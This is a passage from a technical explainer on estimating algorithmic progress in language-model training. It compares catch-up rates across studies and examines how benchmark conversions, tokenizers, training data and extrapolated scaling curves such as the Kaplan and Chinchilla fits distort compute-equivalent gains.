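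The catch-up analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks). The thresholds are five points apart on the index. For each one, the analysis selects the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. Compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average of the lines, rounded to 60 in the title.

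*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a less direct method. It places 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and assumes that

capability = k × ln C + b

Here k measures the benefit of more compute within a family of models that share a recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Over three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averages 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better methods improved performance as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

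In this formula, 1/k magnifies differences just as 1/α does for loss, and k is estimated from only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives k = 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives k = 0.12 and a 20-fold yearly gain. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold.

Both sources also report alternative calculations.

| Source | Procedure | Yearly fall in compute |
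|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | k from all models, most capable models only | 2.7-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | k from model families, distilled models included | 5-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | k from model families, distilled models left out | 6-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison of models with similar capability, median | 10-fold |
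| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Direct comparison of models above each threshold, median | 16-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Regression of capability on compute and date | 20-fold |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Direct comparison of models above each threshold, weighted average | 57-fold |

The gap between 6 and 57 can be split roughly into three factors. Switching to direct comparison within the same study raises the estimate from 6 to 10, a factor of 1.7. Using the other analysis's models, scores and thresholds raises it from 10 to 16, a factor of 1.6. Taking the weighted average instead of the median raises it from 16 to 57, a factor of 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the gap comes from how the catch-up analysis averages its results.

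The weighted average is so high mainly because of the 45-point threshold, where the fitted compute falls almost 30,000-fold a year. Leaving out that threshold would lower the average from 57 to about 25. The first model in the data to reach 45 points was Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with a much smaller estimated total, but training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a similar warning about GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that drop over a year would give a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million.

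A catch-up rate therefore depends heavily on how wasteful the first model at each level was. In the catch-up analysis, leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted average only to 44 and left the median at 16. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the sixfold estimate, suggested reporting one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Shah also pointed out that developers of later models are more likely to have optimized for the benchmarks or trained on text that contains the answers.

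Some of the catch-up gain may also come from developers shifting compute from training to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about one-eleventh of the training compute, a rate of about 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it produced about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests. Much of the saving still seems real, because the base versions of the two models, which had no reasoning training, performed about equally well.

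Distillation, the training of smaller models on a larger one's output, should also help models catch up faster, but the data don't show this clearly. Including distilled models in the sixfold estimate lowers it slightly, to fivefold. However, companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so the distilled and non-distilled groups are probably mixed.

The sixfold figure is also an imperfect estimate for the frontier, because its formula keeps k fixed and so assumes that a year's gain is the same at every level of capability. The researchers say they had too little data to test this assumption. Epoch AI notes more generally that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

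A catch-up rate of 10-fold to 20-fold a year has better support than 60-fold. The catch-up analysis's own final estimate is an expected rate of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Shah agrees that threefold, the older estimate from pretraining alone, is too low for catching up. Their forecasts for the year after September 2025 were also close. The analysis forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model, and Shah forecast a 13-fold fall.

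### Different text and different tokenizers

These estimates use benchmark scores because loss is hard to compare across developers. A language model's loss depends on the text it predicts. If two developers each test a model on held-out text from their own training collection, the one with more repetitive text may get a lower loss even with a worse model. This is partly why Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data.

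Testing both models on a common held-out set removes this problem, but the choice of held-out text can still change the gain. If the set consists of news, a model trained on news articles has an advantage over one trained on computer code. The choice of text does change the gain in figures from the AI company Magic.

The models may also have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, and a tokenizer with longer tokens gives the model more text to predict at each step. Researchers can correct for this by spreading the loss over the bytes of the original text:

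bits per byte = loss per token × tokens per byte / ln 2

Dividing a loss measured in natural logarithms by ln 2 converts it to bits. Davidson and colleagues use a figure of about 0.29 tokens per byte for GPT-2's tokenizer on the Pile, a large collection of English text. At that rate, a loss of 2.5 per token is 1.05 bits per byte. If another tokenizer produces only 0.25 tokens per byte, a model that predicts the same text equally well also scores 1.05 bits per byte, but its loss per token is 2.9.

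Ignoring the difference would badly distort a compute-equivalent gain. On a curve with E = 1.9 and α = 0.093, lowering the loss from 2.9 to 2.5 takes about 240 times as much compute. A researcher who compared the raw losses would conclude that one recipe was 240 times as efficient as the other, although the two models are equally good.

Tokenizers can also substantially affect efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which an inefficient tokenizer raised training costs by up to 68%, but they left tokenizers out of their total because the evidence was too uncertain.

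### Converting a benchmark score into compute

Developers can give the same benchmark to models with any tokenizer and any training data. The difficulty is that a benchmark score has no standard scaling curve, so researchers have to estimate one for each benchmark. Where Davidson and colleagues want more than a lower bound on the gain from a post-training enhancement, they use these steps:

1. Collect the scores of ordinary models trained with different amounts of compute.
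2. Fit a line to score against the logarithm of compute.
3. Measure the score of the enhanced model.
4. Find the compute at which the line reaches that score, and divide it by the enhanced model's training compute.

One example is a technique for solving mathematics problems. A language model writes many candidate solutions, and a second model, the verifier, picks the one most likely to be right. OpenAI researchers had trained verifiers on whether the final answer was correct. They then trained one on human judgments of every reasoning step, and the score rose by about 8 percentage points.

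To convert the 8 points, Davidson and colleagues used a larger model with the older kind of verifier. It had about 200 times as much pretraining compute and scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller model. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 20 points are worth a factor of 200. The gain from 8 points is then

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Small errors in the scores change the result a lot. An improvement of 6 points would give a compute-equivalent gain of 4.9, and 10 points would give 14. The line is also based on only two models, so the data can't show whether it should be straight.

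Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5 on at least one benchmark, and several had gains above 20. The gain from a single technique varied at least as much between benchmarks. Letting a model look up similar passages in a database while it predicts text had an estimated gain of 43 on a set of Wikipedia articles, 8 to 17 on general web pages, and almost none on two other tests. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 when human judges rated its answers, above 130 on some language benchmarks, and none on many others. Davidson and colleagues consider the 3,900 too optimistic, because OpenAI had trained the model to please this kind of judge.

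The measured gain also depends on the choice of baseline models. Using Google's PaLM models, Davidson and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of about 9 or more on several benchmarks. Using data from Anthropic's models on eight other datasets, they found gains of only 1.2 to 2.0 on seven of them. The largest PaLM model had too little training data for its size, so its extra compute improved performance less than it should have, which inflated the gain. The eight other datasets also involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation, where step-by-step reasoning helps most.

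On the eighth dataset, the larger ordinary model scored below the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downward and the conversion to compute was meaningless. The resulting estimated gain of 0.05 therefore doesn't show that step-by-step reasoning made the model 20 times less efficient.

These results are probably too high overall. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does well, and Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest gain they could find on each benchmark unless they had a specific reason to reject it.

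### Near a benchmark's floor and ceiling

A straight line between score and log compute can't hold everywhere, because scores stop at 0% and 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses an S-shaped curve instead. The score barely moves while the benchmark is far too hard, rises fastest around the middle, and flattens again once models can answer nearly every question.

The shape of the scaling curve strongly affects how a gain in score converts to compute. On a hypothetical benchmark where the odds of a correct answer, S/(1 − S) for a score S, are proportional to the square root of training compute, the compute ratio between two scores is the square of the ratio of their odds.

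| Improvement in score | Gain on the S-shaped curve | Gain on a straight line fitted near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 6% | 40 | 1.5 |
| 5% to 10% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% to 55% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% to 95% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 94% to 99% | 40 | 1.5 |

All five rows show an improvement of five points. A straight line fitted to mid-range scores underestimates the gain near either end. A line fitted to scores near the floor overestimates the gain, because it is nearly flat and extending it to higher scores makes the required compute enormous.

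That may explain the most extreme figure reported by Davidson and colleagues. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers, and had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. A straight-line fit gives this combination a gain of 1,200,000 on a hard mathematics benchmark, compared with 6 on an easier one. Davidson and colleagues call some of the estimates from these fits implausibly high and suspect the straight line is wrong. A direct comparison gives only a lower bound. An 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM even without the repeated answers, which implies a gain above 67.

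The true floor and ceiling often differ from 0% and 100%. Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Suppose errors in the invented benchmark limit scores to 95%. An improvement from 90% to 94% then covers four of the five remaining points and represents a gain of 27. A researcher who assumed a ceiling of 100% would calculate a gain of 3.

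Davidson and colleagues gave no compute-equivalent gain for many of the agent programs they reviewed, which let a model run code, store memories or browse the web. A language model alone can't do those things at any size, so the gain is undefined.

Combining many benchmarks reduces these problems, because most models score in the middle range on at least some tests, but it doesn't remove them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models had scored well on them. The paper also reports a version that replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two versions fitted the scores about equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868), so the data provide little evidence about the curve's shape near the ends, where it matters most for the conversion.

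### Separating better data from better models

Unlike loss on a single text, benchmarks can fairly measure gains from better training data. Patel and Han scored their combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Because these scores were noisier than loss, Patel and Han repeated training with different random starting points.

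Better data accounted for a gain of 12.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with 3.7 for better model recipes. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest ones come from much larger scrapes of the internet, filtered more carefully. UltraFineWeb, for instance, was filtered with a classifier trained to pick out text likely to improve a model's performance.

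Results from larger runs suggest that a data gain of this size is plausible. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claimed tenfold gain for one newer collection from a study in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP.

However, the choice of benchmarks may favor the newer data. If developers filter text by how much it helps on question-answering tests, those tests will show a larger gain than the data would bring in other uses. Loss on held-out OpenWebText would instead favor the 2019 collection.

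Patel and Han have their own reasons to doubt that the 12.0 and 3.7 would hold at larger scale. Small models benefit a lot from the removal of low-quality text because they have little capacity. A large model may be able to learn from the useful parts of a messy collection without much harm from the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Modern developers need even more text because they overtrain their models, by up to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio according to Patel and Han.

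They also think the experiment undervalues the changes to models. Many of those changes were meant to keep large training runs stable or fit them into the available memory. An old recipe may work well at 10¹⁹ FLOP but fail at 10²⁴, and a comparison at the smaller scale does not measure the benefit of a newer recipe that avoids the failure.

However, the advantage of the newer collections could grow with compute, because larger runs would have to repeat OpenWebText. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText is large enough for that, so the gain of 12.0 mostly reflects the quality of the newer collections, not their size. A run of 10²¹ FLOP would need about 58 billion tokens, and a developer limited to OpenWebText would have to go through it more than six times.

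## Extending the baseline curve beyond its training runs

The best new models usually outperform every model trained with the baseline recipe. To calculate the compute-equivalent gain, a researcher then has to fit a curve to the existing baseline runs and extend it to the new model's performance. The resulting estimate of the compute the baseline would need is a prediction about a run nobody has done, and a small error in the curve can change it by a factor of ten.

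### How the error grows

Suppose the largest baseline run used compute C₀, and the new model's reducible loss is q times lower than that run's. On a power-law curve, the baseline needs

C/C₀ = q^(1/α)

If the new model has half the reducible loss of the last baseline run, q is 2. The table shows how much the answer depends on the scaling exponent.

| Scaling exponent α | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
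|---|---|---|
| 0.070 | 14.9% | 20,000 times |
| 0.067 | 14.3% | 31,000 times |
| 0.060 | 12.9% | 104,000 times |

The three curves would look nearly the same over a tenfold range of compute, but their predictions differ by up to a factor of five. The new model's compute is known, so any error in the baseline's compute causes a proportional error in the gain.

Taking logarithms gives log(C/C₀) = (log q)/α, so if the fitted exponent is 10% too low, the estimated distance in orders of magnitude is 11% too long. This overstates the baseline's compute by a factor that grows with distance, from 1.3 when the true distance is tenfold to 3.2 when it is 31,000-fold and 4.6 when it is a millionfold. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same pattern in forecasts of loss, where the effect of uncertainty about the exponent is proportional to the logarithmic distance from the pilot runs.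 Uncertainty about the irreducible loss adds to the error.

### How sensitive the gain of 3,360 is

Gundlach and colleagues used runs of about 10¹⁷ FLOP to estimate a total gain of 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They had to extend the transformer's curve about 65,000-fold. By their fits, an LSTM would need 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the transformer, so they had to extend the LSTM's curve to about 470 million times the compute of its largest run.

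To test how much this matters, they varied the gap between the two fitted scaling exponents, 0.093 and 0.067, by 25% (about 0.0065) in each direction. They did this in two ways, which gave very different results.

| What stays fixed when the exponent changes | Lowest total gain | Central estimate | Highest total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485 | 3,360 | 35,860 |
| The coefficient A | 17 | 3,360 | 2.16 million |

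The difference comes from the point around which the curve turns. If the coefficient stays fixed, the curve turns around its value at 1 FLOP, sixteen orders of magnitude below the fitted range, so a small change in slope moves the whole measured part of the curve. The LSTM's fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP is 5.26, but changing its exponent by 0.0065 in either direction makes it 6.17 or 4.55. The transformer's loss at that compute is 4.70, so a loss of 4.55 would put the LSTM ahead. The LSTM was behind in the experiment, so the runs rule out the curves that produced the estimates of 17 and 2.16 million.

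Anchoring the curve at 10¹⁶ FLOP keeps the loss there at its measured value, so only the extension changes. The range of 485 to 35,860 is therefore the better guide to the uncertainty. It is still a scenario, not a confidence interval, because Gundlach and colleagues chose the 25% figure themselves.

The same change in the LSTM's exponent has much less effect at smaller scales. The next table shows how the change affects the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM, calculated from the rounded published constants.

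| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Gain at the new level | Range when the LSTM's exponent changes by 0.0065 | LSTM compute needed, relative to the largest LSTM run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 15 | 12 to 20 | 1.5 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 37 | 22 to 70 | 37 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 220 | 75 to 840 | 22,000 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,600 | 500 to 39,000 | 470 million times |

Even the narrow published interval of ±0.001 for the LSTM's exponent gives a range of about 2,600 to 5,000 in the bottom row, and that interval doesn't include errors from poor tuning. If the LSTM's settings were slightly worse at some sizes than at others, the points could all lie close to a line with the wrong slope.

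Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers and the better split between parameters and tokens. That share varies less than the total. It is still about 85% if the total gain is 485-fold, and about two thirds if the gain is 17-fold.

### Why irreducible loss mattered less here

Gundlach and colleagues also repeated their calculation with irreducible losses between 1.6 and 2.2 instead of 1.9. This changed the total gain much less than varying the exponents did.

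This is partly because they used the same irreducible loss E for both architectures. A higher E leaves less reducible loss in every run, so the same measurements imply a steeper curve for both architectures, and the effects on the gain partly cancel. Refitting each curve through its losses at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP gives a rough check. With E at 1.6, the exponents are 0.061 for the LSTM and 0.083 for the transformer, and the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 2,400. With E at 2.2, they are 0.074 and 0.106, and the gain is about 6,000. This large change in E changes the gain by a factor of 2.5, compared with almost 80 for the change in exponent.

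The cancellation fails if E differs between the two recipes. Keeping the transformer's E at 1.9 and refitting the LSTM with an E of 1.8 gives a gain of about 1,700, while an E of 2.0 gives about 8,800. A researcher who fits E separately for each recipe can easily make an error of this size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) fitted scaling laws to several independent samples of 128 runs, using models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of irreducible loss varied widely.

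This affected their comparison of two ways of placing normalization layers in a transformer: pre-norm, which puts them before each block, and post-norm, which puts them after. Pre-norm did better at every scale they considered reliable. When they extended the curves with a separate irreducible loss for each design, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm, but when both designs shared one irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. The predicted winner at large scale therefore depended on whether the designs shared an irreducible loss, which they could not test with their runs.

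### What went wrong with Kaplan's scaling law

A trend fitted to small runs may not hold for larger ones. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.88, and lowered the exponent to 0.73 after adjusting for batch size. Hoffmann and colleagues, who used larger runs, found an exponent of about 0.5. These exponents are separate from α, which describes how loss falls and is usually near 0.1 in recent work on web text.

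Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the difference by training more than 900 models. They first reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result with similar methods, then corrected one problem at a time. At each stage, they extended the trend to the compute budget of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and predicted the best model size.

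| Method | Exponent for model size | Predicted best size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 | 3 trillion parameters |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Also tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.497 | 77 billion |

Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute of the last layer, which converts the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. This layer accounts for about 10% of the compute in the larger models that Porian and colleagues tested, but about 90% in the smallest. The omission therefore made small models seem to use much less compute than they did.

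The second problem was the warmup, when the learning rate rises gradually at the start of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For many small models, this was longer than the best training run for their size. These models needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, so it looked as if small compute budgets should go mostly to data.

The third problem was that all models used a batch size of about 524,000 tokens. With batches that large, a small model on a small budget makes only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other AdamW setting separately for each model size. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, the way the learning rate falls during training. Correcting that changed the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and Porian and colleagues reached their final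 result of 0.497 without it.

All three problems distorted the small runs more than the large ones, and did so smoothly, so they changed the slope without adding much scatter. Checking how well the trend fit the data would therefore not have revealed them. The first row's trend had an R² of 0.999 and a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.85, while the corrected trend had a slightly lower R² of 0.997.

Poorly chosen training settings for the baseline can bias a compute-equivalent gain in either direction. If they hurt the baseline mainly at small scale, its loss falls too quickly as the runs get larger. The extended curve then predicts too low a loss for the baseline, and the gain comes out too low. If researchers tune the baseline on small models and reuse those settings on larger ones, its curve is too shallow and the gain comes out too high.

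Small models are also harder to tune. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings on models of different sizes and measured what share came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for those with 134 million. With only 4 or 16 settings per size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Gundlach and colleagues kept the batch size at 128 for every model, so their exponents could contain some error from imperfect tuning.

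Kaplan and colleagues' mistakes did less harm to their curve of loss against compute than to their rule for choosing a model's size. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, poor settings raised the loss of the small runs, while leaving the last layer out of the count understated their compute. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the loss curves before and after correction almost overlap. Porian and colleagues think this may be a coincidence. Developers who followed the rule for model size still wasted compute at large scale.

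### Correcting the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' own loss formula contained an error too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the results of 240 training runs from the colours of points in a published plot and fitted the same formula to them. They got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original constants fit these runs much worse, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the exponent for tokens from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the token term about 13% too large for a dataset of 10¹¹ tokens. Their fitting program also stopped before it found the best constants, because it minimized the average error instead of the sum.

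The early stop also made the interval misleadingly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the original study probably had fewer than 500. At Chinchilla's scale, the original fit gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, which their other two methods supported. The corrected fit also gives about 20.

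Each version of the formula implies a compute-optimal scaling curve. The table shows how much compute each curve requires, calculated with the original, unrounded constants.

| Target loss | Compute by the original fit (FLOP) | Compute by the corrected fit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 9.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 2.0 | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 1.9 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.8 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | No amount is enough |

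The two fits give nearly the same compute at a loss of 2.3, which is within the range of the experiments, but differ by a factor of about 20 at a loss of 1.9. If this recipe were the baseline, a gain calculated at 1.9 would differ by the same factor, depending only on when the fitting program stopped.

The reconstructed losses are accurate only to about 0.01, and Besiroglu and colleagues left out five unusual runs with very little data per parameter. Their corrected constants are therefore uncertain too, with a standard error of 0.03 for the irreducible loss. But the correction already lowers a published estimate of the gain from replacing Kaplan's rule. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 3.7 using the original rounded constants, and the corrected constants give about 2.4.

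### Different curves that fit the same runs

Even when the fitting program works properly, several sets of constants may fit the same training runs well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard method to fit Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to four collections of runs, including the Chinchilla data and similar results for Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that fitted each collection at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute predicted for a given loss differed between the highest and lowest curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection.

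Some of this ambiguity comes from poor optimization. The standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value, so many other curves could fit the data as well or better. But better optimization doesn't always solve the problem. In a test with ten artificial data points, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves implied a 75-fold difference in compute. They designed this example to be ambiguous, so it shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

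The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas on large collections of runs. On one collection, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula had an R² of 0.995, but its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

Long extrapolations can still succeed. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a description of a set of open language models, the developers published a forecast for their largest model before training it. The forecast was based on runs with up to 1/300 of that model's compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss. On a curve like Gundlach and colleagues' transformer curve at a loss of 2.66, a 0.2% error corresponds to about 8% of compute. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a similar success with models of particle collisions, where a fit to small runs predicted five larger runs, with up to 113 times the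 compute, to within 0.7%.

Delphi is also one of the four collections that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied. At least one of the extreme curves for it must have been wrong by a factor of almost 4 or more in compute, even though it fitted the small runs well. The developers' success therefore depended on choosing a good curve as well as having good data. They had also planned their recipe and series of runs for extrapolation. Researchers who use an old recipe as a baseline rarely have such a series, and often need to extend the curve much further than 300-fold.

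### Extending benchmark scores

Researchers can also extrapolate benchmark accuracy from training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this for 12 benchmarks with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, they used the formula

−ln Q = A/C^α

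where Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted A and α separately for each benchmark, using runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest of these.

The average error was 2.0 percentage points, but it was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula had an average error of 2.5 points. It was much better on some benchmarks and much worse on others, so it is unclear from the runs which shape of curve is better.

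These errors are small for a developer who wants a rough forecast of the next model's performance, but they matter more for a compute-equivalent gain. On a benchmark where the odds of a correct answer grow with the square root of compute, an error of 5.6 percentage points near 55% changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.6. Krajewski and colleagues extended their curves less than tenfold, so their results provide little evidence about the errors in a baseline curve extended to thousands of times more compute.

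Earlier researchers often predicted the loss from compute and then converted it into accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from compute and found that this extrapolated better, because errors in the two-step method compound. Their formula assumes that accuracy approaches 100% with enough compute, which overstates the possible score on a benchmark with mistakes in its answer key. They also ignored runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing, because those results were too noisy. An old training recipe that scores close to random guessing at every size that is practical to train may therefore leave too few usable results to fit a curve.

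### Baseline runs that could not exist

The gain is undefined if the baseline levels off before it reaches the new model's performance. It can be hard to tell whether a gain is undefined or just very large.

Porian and colleagues fitted a loss curve to their tuned runs, then repeated the fit with one and two more measurements. The estimated irreducible loss fell from 2.01 to 1.78 and then to 1.68, and the scaling exponent fell from 0.106 to 0.096 and then to 0.092. At a loss of 3.2, within the range of the runs, the three curves give almost the same compute. At 2.3, the first gives about 10²⁵ FLOP and the third about 2 × 10²³. At 2.0, the third gives about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the first never reaches that loss, so a gain measured there would be undefined with the first curve and finite with the third.

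A baseline can also run out of training text. If an LSTM used 20 tokens per parameter, matching the transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would take about 12.5 trillion tokens. That is about 20 times the size of RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages that Porian and colleagues used. Matching a transformer trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1,300 trillion tokens, about 2,000 times the size of RefinedWeb.

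The loss formula shows what happens when the text is limited. If a developer has only D tokens and uses each one once, a larger model can shrink the parameter term but not the token term. The loss can't fall below

E + A₂/D^b

With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, this limit is about 2.29. A compute-optimal run with unlimited text would reach the same loss at about 10²¹ FLOP. The constants come from a different collection of text, so the exact limit would differ, but no baseline run under these conditions could match a newer model whose loss is below it.

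If developers repeat training text, a curve fitted to single-pass runs will understate the compute the baseline needs. Little public data exists for estimating the effect of repetition. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses five published collections of language-model runs and identifies only one public collection in which models repeat their training text.

Researchers need to state what data the baseline can use. If it is limited to its original dataset, its performance may level off fairly early. If it can use as much text of the same quality as it needs, the gain stays finite but assumes a dataset that may not exist.

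### Shortening and testing the extension

The most direct way to avoid extrapolating is to train the new recipe at the baseline's scale. A researcher can train smaller transformers until one matches the best LSTM, instead of estimating how large an LSTM would have to be to match a modern transformer. The comparison then uses two actual runs, and the new one takes little compute. It measures the gain at the LSTM's level of performance, so it can't replace an estimate at the frontier if the gain grows with compute.

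Existing runs can also give a lower bound at the new level without extrapolation. By the fitted curves, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP has a loss of 4.78, while a transformer reaches 4.70 with 10¹⁶, so the transformer's gain at a loss of 4.70 must be more than 10. Extending the LSTM curve gives an estimate of about 15. Similar bounds are useful when a baseline seems to level off, because "more than 10" remains true even if the exact gain is undefined.

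When an extension is unavoidable, researchers can leave the largest baseline run out of the fit and test the curve against it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this, along with checking whether the errors follow a pattern. If the largest runs all fall on the same side of the curve, the formula may be missing a change in slope. Lourie and colleagues used a version of this test when comparing pre-norm and post-norm, fitting each curve to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and testing it at 134 million. They chose a few widely separated sizes because they expected these to be more informative than many similar ones.

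Expressing the error as a ratio of compute makes the test stricter. Porian and colleagues trained one extra model with about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, three times their largest earlier budget, and reached a loss of 2.943. The curve from their first fit, with rounded constants, predicts 3.01. That prediction is only 2% off, but on that curve a 2% difference in loss corresponds to roughly a factor of 2 in compute.

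Passing such a test supports only a limited further extension. Suppose a held-out LSTM run uses ten times the compute of the other runs, and its reducible loss is within 1% of the prediction. The exponent could still be wrong by about ln(1.01)/ln(10) = 0.0043. Starting from 10¹⁷ FLOP, that error would raise or lower the gain of 3,600 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by a factor of 3 to 4. A held-out run with 100 times the compute and the same accuracy would reduce that factor to about 2.

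Researchers can report the remaining uncertainty as a range. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend calculating the highest and lowest predictions among all curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. Their method guarantees these limits for a chosen formula. Most estimates of compute-equivalent gains use a curve with three constants, for which each limit took less than a minute to calculate. The method still takes too much computation for the five-constant formula when the fits must be very close to the best one. It also doesn't cover errors in the runs, such as the warmup problem in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, so researchers still need to vary the tuning and the anchored exponent.

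Researchers who publish a gain should also report how far they extended the baseline curve, measured as the compute of the hypothetical baseline run divided by that of the largest real one. For the transformer's gain over the LSTM, this ratio is 1.5 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 470 million at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Without these ratios, readers cannot tell that the gain of 15 at the smaller scale is almost a measurement, while the gain of 3,600 at the larger scale is mostly a forecast.

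## Gains reported for recent frontier models

Companies that report gains in training efficiency rarely publish the baseline, performance level or scaling curve behind the number. Davidson guesses at how they calculate the gain, and shows with invented numbers that another method would give a lower gain for the same two recipes.

### The same recipes at two levels of compute

Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2026 trains a new one with better algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The natural way to calculate the gain is to find the compute at which the 2025 recipe's scaling curve reaches the 2026 model's performance. If that compute is 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3, which Davidson rounds to 3.

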